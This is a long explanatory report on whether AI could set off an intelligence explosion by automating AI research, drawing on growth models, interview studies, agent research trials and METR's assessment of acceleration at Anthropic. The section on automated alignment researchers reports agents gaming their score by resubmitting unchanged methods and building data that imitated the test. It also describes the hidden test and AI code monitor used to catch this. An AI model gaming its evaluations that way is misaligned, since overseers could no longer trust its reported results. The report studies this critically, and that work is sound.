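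If capability reaches infinity by a certain date, its curve on a graph rises towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that this requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the gains to add up without limit. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years and the total keeps growing without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. If each round instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years, and even a small fixed gain from each produces an asymptote.

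Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, take seconds, but they probably stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines can take decades.

A minimum generation time does not rule out an explosion in the sense of years of progress compressed into months. In one scenario Ord finds plausible, AI progress speeds up as generations become shorter, then settles into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually levels off. If generations stopped shortening at one month and each doubled capability, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if AI only made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring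 a decade of advances.

This makes an explosion hard to identify from early data. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would suggest that it would become infinite at a finite date. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

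### Why human intelligence has not exploded

François Chollet raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. General intelligence already exists in people, and it has not exploded by itself. The reasoning can be put like this:

1. People have had general intelligence for a very long time, and some of them have tried to understand and improve thinking.
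2. No person working alone has designed a mind better than their own. Progress has come from many people building on one another's work, with the help of writing, instruments and institutions.
3. This larger system does improve itself, since better computers help engineers design better computers. But keeping up the pace has taken more and more researchers.
4. A machine with human-level general intelligence would be one more mind in the same system. It would contribute as people do, without setting off an explosion.

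Chollet has since suggested that there may be little room for intelligence to improve beyond the human level. In posts that Asia Times quoted, he described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because improvements eventually become too small to matter. How much this limits machines depends on how close people already are to the best possible ratio, which nobody has measured. The ratio also covers only how well a mind uses what it is given, so two equally efficient minds can achieve very different things if one has a thousand times the memory or can read a shelf of books in a minute.

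For an intelligence explosion to make AI systems vastly more intelligent than people, progress would have to keep accelerating over a very long range, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects to assuming that it will. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that such sustained growth is a strong assumption, and note that something usually slows growth in finite natural systems well before it approaches infinity. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond physical and computational limits. An estimate of r based on the past decade is therefore weak evidence about systems millions of times more efficient than today's.

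The strength of this objection depends on how much growth an explosion needs. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster after efficiency has doubled about 8.5 times, a gain of roughly 360-fold. That is about three years of progress at today's pace. According to Genewein and colleagues, the efficiency of AI algorithms has risen about threefold a year for a decade, or nearly 60,000-fold in total. A further 360-fold gain does not seem extraordinary, although the earlier gains came while computing power was also growing fast. Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that growth would be unlimited, but much weaker against the claim that several years of progress could happen in months.

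The usual answer to Chollet is that machines have advantages people lack. One is that developers can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn afterwards. When a brilliant scientist dies, by contrast, most of that person's skill is lost, and training a successor takes decades.

Chan and colleagues used a simple calculation to estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test of AI research skills, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate counts all of the company's capacity for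 running models, including what its customers now use.

Faster thinking helps with work that researchers have to do one step at a time. If an argument has a hundred steps and each depends on the last, a thousand extra people add little, but someone who thinks ten times faster can finish in a tenth of the time. However, faster thinking cannot shorten a training run or a long experiment.

An AI system could also work on the code, data and training method of its successor, whereas people cannot redesign their own brains. But a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them alone which changes would make it a better researcher. A general system would probably have to improve its successor much as people do now, by trying new training methods and testing the results, so it would still need chips and time.

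These advantages refute the last step of Chollet's argument, because developers can copy a machine millions of times and so add far more than one mind. They do not refute the step before it, because human research has also had more and more minds to draw on. The number of researchers in the United States grew about a hundredfold over seven decades, and many fields needed a growing number just to maintain their pace. AI could bring the same expansion within months or years, and the research would itself produce the new researchers. Whether that is enough depends on r and on the supply of chips, which we cannot infer from human history alone.

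### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what automated AI research might look like, what could limit it, and its risks.

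Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Almost all accepted that AI might improve itself recursively, although the study reports in one passage that one interviewee rejected the idea and in another that two did. Despite this broad acceptance, sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in eleven interviews and limited data in five.

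Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI systems can already produce plenty. One researcher at a leading company said self-improvement requires a minimum level of ability, such as a model being able to rank its own answers. A startup founder suggested that generality matters because a model with very uneven skills could get stuck wherever it was weak, whereas one with even skills could improve in every way that mattered.

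Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems first, which may make them better informed. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have commercial reasons to encourage optimism. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

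The study is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll. The sample was small and not random, and only about 14% of those invited took part. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified participants' positions on several questions. The interviews took place before any of 2026's AI systems were released. Most importantly for whether general intelligence would be enough, Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that contribute to AI research, which need not be generally intelligent. The doubts about computing power and data would also apply to a generally intelligent system, but the doubts about research ideas would not apply to one that could come up with ideas as well as people can.

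### One general system or millions of copies

Good described a single machine far more intelligent than any person. Today's definitions of general intelligence require less, so the number of systems matters much more. At a company with 2,000 researchers, adding one AI system as good as each of them would increase research labour by 0.05%, while adding a million would increase it about 500-fold.

How soon a company can go from one system to a million depends mainly on cost. If the first general system were as expensive to run as the first automated researchers might be, general intelligence would exist for a while without an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction would take one to just over three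 years. If the system were cheap to run from the start, there would be almost no delay.

A million copies of a good researcher may also be less useful than a million different researchers. The copies would share the same training and blind spots, so many of them might pursue the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would reduce λ. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers could make the workforce more varied by training some copies as specialists and then duplicating those.

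It is also unclear whether a large enough workforce could produce a system more intelligent than its members. Most current models don't cover this question, because they describe only a labour explosion. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where it was worthwhile. But no one has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. If no number of weaker researchers can replace someone like Alec Radford, making each copy slightly more able could add more to research than another million copies. If the workforce could not find a way to do that, it might very quickly exhaust the ideas it was able to find and then slow down.

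## How well present systems do AI research, and how general that ability is

Present AI systems can outdo skilled people at AI research when a computer can score every attempt, but they do badly when they have to work out what would answer a question. Most research lies between these extremes, so this section presents the evidence in order of how much people decide before the AI system starts work.

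### Search with an automatic score

The most specialised of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It does nothing except improve computer programs, in a cycle:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any solution.
2. A language model proposes changes to the first program.
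3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go into a collection, and the language model starts the next round from those.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results in 2025 improved AI development. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one of the main calculations in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way of assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of their capacity, and simplified a circuit in a future AI chip. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so these models had helped to speed up the training of their successors slightly.

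AlphaEvolve needs little judgement because the evaluator scores the changes it proposes. If only one change in a hundred is an improvement, a system that tries 10,000 changes will produce about 100 improvements and 9,900 failures. Somebody would have to sort through them all if there were no reliable score to identify the improvements.

People still write the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematical users worked with the system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer also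 supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

Other developers have since extended this kind of search to more of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results. In one project from May 2026, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. Another project, from July, created a small feedback loop in which one AI system improved the tools and instructions of a second system that ran experiments. The first system kept the changes that scored better on separate tests, which people chose.

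### Research with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

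Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster. The comparison also doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. But the speedup on the same task rose from 3 times to 52 times in a year, which is good evidence of fast improvement at this kind of work.

Inventing a method is a harder test than just speeding up code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem from AI safety, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their success was measured on a scale from the weak supervisor's performance to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, for instance, closing a quarter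 of the gap would mean reaching 65%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours of work, which is around ten times the two people's combined time if they worked ordinary hours. Anthropic adds that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents designed every experiment within those limits.

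#### The automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most informative comparison with people. It studies ten ways language models misbehave, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or giving in to tricks that get round safety training. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

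Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that helped on three tests and did nothing on a fourth would therefore score zero. They also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general ability.

The 28 human researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

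However, the agents could see a score and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. This difference matters a great deal under the harsh scoring rule. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed some of the failed ideas.

The agents also had far more attempts, with roughly 150 scored methods per problem against about four human ideas. If both sides drew their ideas from the same bell curve of quality, the best of 150 would be expected to lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about one. The agents could therefore have won through quantity alone. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods.

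Another part of the study is more relevant to judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. If expert judgement about where to start were essential for this kind of research, the first group should have done better. The human ideas may have helped little because all the agents had read the same survey of earlier methods, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair try.

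In an early trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an unfinished version of a leading model, Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, they brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. The trial covered one part of making a model, with known tests, but AI companies do that part in practice.

An automatic score can replace judgement only if it is hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test. People had anticipated much of this, so they hid one test from the agents and had a separate AI monitor read the agents' code. Designing a score that is hard to cheat is itself a research skill, and in all these studies people did that work.

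### Open-ended research

Open-ended research comes with no score, so developers have often used peer review instead. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. The developers had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers an AI had written. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

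A workshop is less selective than a main conference, and this one specialised in negative and unexpected results. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from such acceptances. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because reviewing is this unpredictable, submitting more papers raises the chance that a weak one is accepted. If three weak papers each have a one-in-three chance, the chance that at least one gets in is about 70%.

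#### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question from each of two research papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work.

One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly, and work without access to the right answers.

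The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model use, plus credit for experiments. They could search the web, hand work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done some parts of the work well:

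| Part of the work | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Background reading | Impressed both reviewers, though the final papers cited only 16 and 36 works, against 52 and 69 in the originals |
| First hypotheses | Proposed reasonable ideas, close to the original researchers' own early ones |
| Engineering | Ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help |
| Choice of data | Relied mostly on small, hand-picked or artificial examples |
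| Honesty | Dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them |
| Writing | Produced dense papers that broke the conference's page limit |

Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected AI to be worse at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out. Here the first ideas were good enough, and the agents handled the engineering but made poor decisions once those ideas ran into problems.

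The agent working on personality traits planned to spend 42 hours comparing approaches but settled on one after five, because a quick test of the first approach had given some positive results. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but used them to build a case that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

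Criticism did not help the agents much. In about fifteen rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

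Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software to check whether the agent software was at fault. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, before testing any idea on a large enough scale. It found real data of the right kind, whereas the earlier agent had used mostly artificial data, but it too failed to produce a new contribution.

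Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also co-authored the evaluation, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews. Bias could explain a low score for a borderline paper, but not papers that broke the page limit or drew a general conclusion from six failed attempts.

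A more serious objection is that the agents had to submit a paper even if they had no good result after six days, whereas a human researcher would carry on or say so. This may explain the weak negative findings, but not why the agents gave up on their better ideas so early. The test also left out the strongest systems. Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test them properly. OpenAI (2026) has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its most capable broadly deployed model. With progress this fast, the findings may soon be out of date.

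### What the AI companies report about themselves

The companies can observe far more research than any outside evaluator, but they choose what to measure and what to publish.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement using moments from its own researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

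The person was already known to have chosen badly at these 129 moments, so 64% is not very impressive. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose well four times out of five, a model's suggestion would be better at about 29% of all moments. The model could still be a valuable adviser if the researcher could tell which suggestions to accept.

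OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, an intern does not choose its own problems.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the intern needs considerable supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share excludes failed tasks, so if 70% of such tasks succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 35% of the total without help. But six months is long enough to include much weaker models, so the latest ones may need less help than the average suggests. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures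 cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This measure may understate planning, since a decision that takes weeks to reach may fill only a paragraph. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is more informative.

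In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Someone else may still have chosen the goal of the work that Claude leads, so the index doesn't measure how much research would continue without people.

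#### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also tracks AI self-improvement, as one of three kinds of dangerous capability along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires close to full automation of AI research. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or make a model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

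In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold for self-improvement, though the company treated them as High in the other two categories. The thresholds are not on a common scale, so this doesn't prove that the models were worse at AI research than at hacking. But the self-improvement rating is in tension with OpenAI's claim at launch that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

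OpenAI's High level is about assistance, so a model could reach it by being an excellent engineer for people who make all the important decisions. A High rating for a later model would be evidence of valuable partial automation, but only a Critical rating would suggest that AI could do the research without people.

### Judgement and the necessity view

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that AI is of little use in research until it becomes general. AlphaEvolve can only improve code, yet it improved the training of Google's own models, and agents can now invent training methods when someone gives them a reliable way to score the results. Most of these systems have broad knowledge, but they show that a system can excel at part of AI research without being able to do a researcher's whole job.

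The failures fit better with the claim that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism that present systems lack. Ruthenis, who made the boldest version of this claim, would expect a language model to combine familiar ideas well but get stuck when a problem needed a new way of looking at it. The agents given the two unpublished questions failed in roughly that way. But they also misjudged how much time they had and forgot instructions, which has little to do with inventing concepts. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was creativity, judgement or a tendency to stick with an early view. They also found that agents did better research when they could reason for longer, so at least part of the ability comes in degrees.

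This evidence gives the most support to the breadth argument, that a complete AI researcher would be able to do most other computer work. The agents were weak at the general skills the argument relies on, such as noticing that a plan had failed, telling a serious criticism from a trivial one, and spending a budget sensibly. The weaknesses also appear outside research. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, with notes on what they had learned, and did not improve.

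Open-ended research is hard for agents partly because they have to decide what would count as success, not only because the projects are long. A similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself, but an app has a fairly clear finishing point. If developers find a general way to teach agents to decide what counts as success, research and many office jobs could become automatable at about the same time.

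Developers might instead find a way to teach this ability for AI research alone. The AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' bad papers. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, their verdicts could provide the score that open-ended research lacks, and developers could train agents on it much as they now train them on code. Nobody knows yet whether this would work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A better test would give the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers. If they could tell the two apart, and training against their verdicts produced good researchers that were still poor at office work, that would be strong evidence against the breadth argument.

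An explosion might still start before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, much of AI research may resemble the fixed-goal tasks that AI already does well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. The evidence that full automation requires something close to general intelligence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an explosion requires it.

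## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

If systems short of general intelligence can drive an intelligence explosion, their effect should be visible in how fast AI improves. Three claims are easy to confuse: that AI helps AI researchers, that it makes models improve faster than before, and that this acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without additional staff or chips.

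There is plenty of evidence that AI helps researchers. Since November 2026 there has also been fairly good evidence that it has sped up progress at one company, Anthropic. The evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is much thinner, and a rough calculation published in September suggests that the feedback was still too weak to sustain it.

### Help for individual researchers

Controlled experiments give the smallest estimates. METR (2026) reported in February that developers in its early-2025 trial took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, again with an interval that included zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up such developers by late 2025. The later trial may have missed the largest gains because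 it may have left out the developers and tasks that benefited most.

Estimates from inside AI companies are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card. By October, staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

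The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the speedup from the amount of code produced rather than from self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output must have risen by less. In a standard economic model, if nothing else changes, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output when coding accounts for half of research, and twice the output when it accounts for a third. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher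 achieves, assuming that each line of code is worth as much as before. This assumption is doubtful, since AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Why a steady index does not settle the matter

The most widely used measure of overall progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year.

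The index began rising faster in 2024, but AI research agents probably did not cause the change. Epoch AI found that it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three of four measures of capability, these models showed an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Human researchers can evidently speed up progress by finding a better method, so faster progress does not prove that AI is improving itself.

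A straight line does not prove the opposite either, because steady growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency would produce roughly the same line. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 or 10 points. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold, which would add another 7. The total, 16 or 17 points a year, is slightly above the observed trend.

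However, steady growth in efficiency has required rapid growth in research staff and computing power. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If hiring slowed and AI systems made up the difference, the index would stay on trend even though AI was doing a growing share of the research. The index would also rise above trend without any help from AI if companies bought chips faster. Identifying AI's contribution therefore requires data on how compute and staff changed, most of which companies keep secret.

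Claude Mythos Preview showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether AI is speeding up AI progress. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model seemed to be ahead of the trend, especially on tasks where a model works independently. But it was a single data point, and Anthropic might have achieved this result with an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.

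### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR was able to check this explanation from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and they held about 15 interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week after that work ended. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the assessment at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

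METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi argues that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

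METR was "confident that the acceleration was not due to" faster growth in training compute. It had the compute figures, so it could check whether compute had grown faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic kept using more compute, which still explains much of its progress, but compute growing at the same rate as before doesn't explain why progress sped up.

Suppose Anthropic's index responds to compute and efficiency as the public ECI does, with compute having contributed 9 points a year and efficiency, meaning better algorithms and data, 7. If the yearly total then rose 1.9-fold while compute's contribution stayed at 9, efficiency would now have to contribute about 21 points, three times as much as before. Either research has sped up by more than the headline figure suggests, or the index exaggerates the improvement. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check,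 and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

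#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that "a majority (perhaps ≈80%)" of the current acceleration is due to AI, in a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion. Even with faster growth in compute ruled out, other causes could include more staff, better data and good ideas from people. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR distrusts these sources when they give large numbers.

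Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

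The redactions make the estimate less useful as public evidence, but they are no reason to think it is too high. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. According to Zvi, the METR team did not expect a substantial acceleration.

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. If METR is right about the cause, AI systems that cannot do a researcher's whole job have already changed the pace of progress. That would count against the view that AI has little effect on research until it is generally intelligent, but not against the more careful view that only self-sustaining acceleration requires general intelligence.

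### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's own test is whether AI has made its research at least twice as fast. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

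Later documents came closer to claiming a doubling. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

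Part of the disagreement is about what has to double. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI has raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic would then meet a test that requires its models to be improving twice as fast, but not one that requires AI itself to have doubled the speed of its research. The confidence interval on the overall figure is 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with much confidence whether that figure is above or below two.

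A test for doubling can at least detect danger earlier than a test for full automation. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

If AI tools double the speed of research, that could be a one-time increase. If the tools then stop getting more useful, progress continues at the new speed, or slows down as ideas become harder to find.

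Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the acceleration was already sustaining itself. They combined staff, chips for experiments and AI labour into a single quantity called research effort. The condition is then that the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. This is r, estimated from all research inputs together. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experimental compute, so the estimate is 1.
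2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 of an ECI point.
3. The response of research effort to capability is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. Hardly any direct evidence exists, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be.

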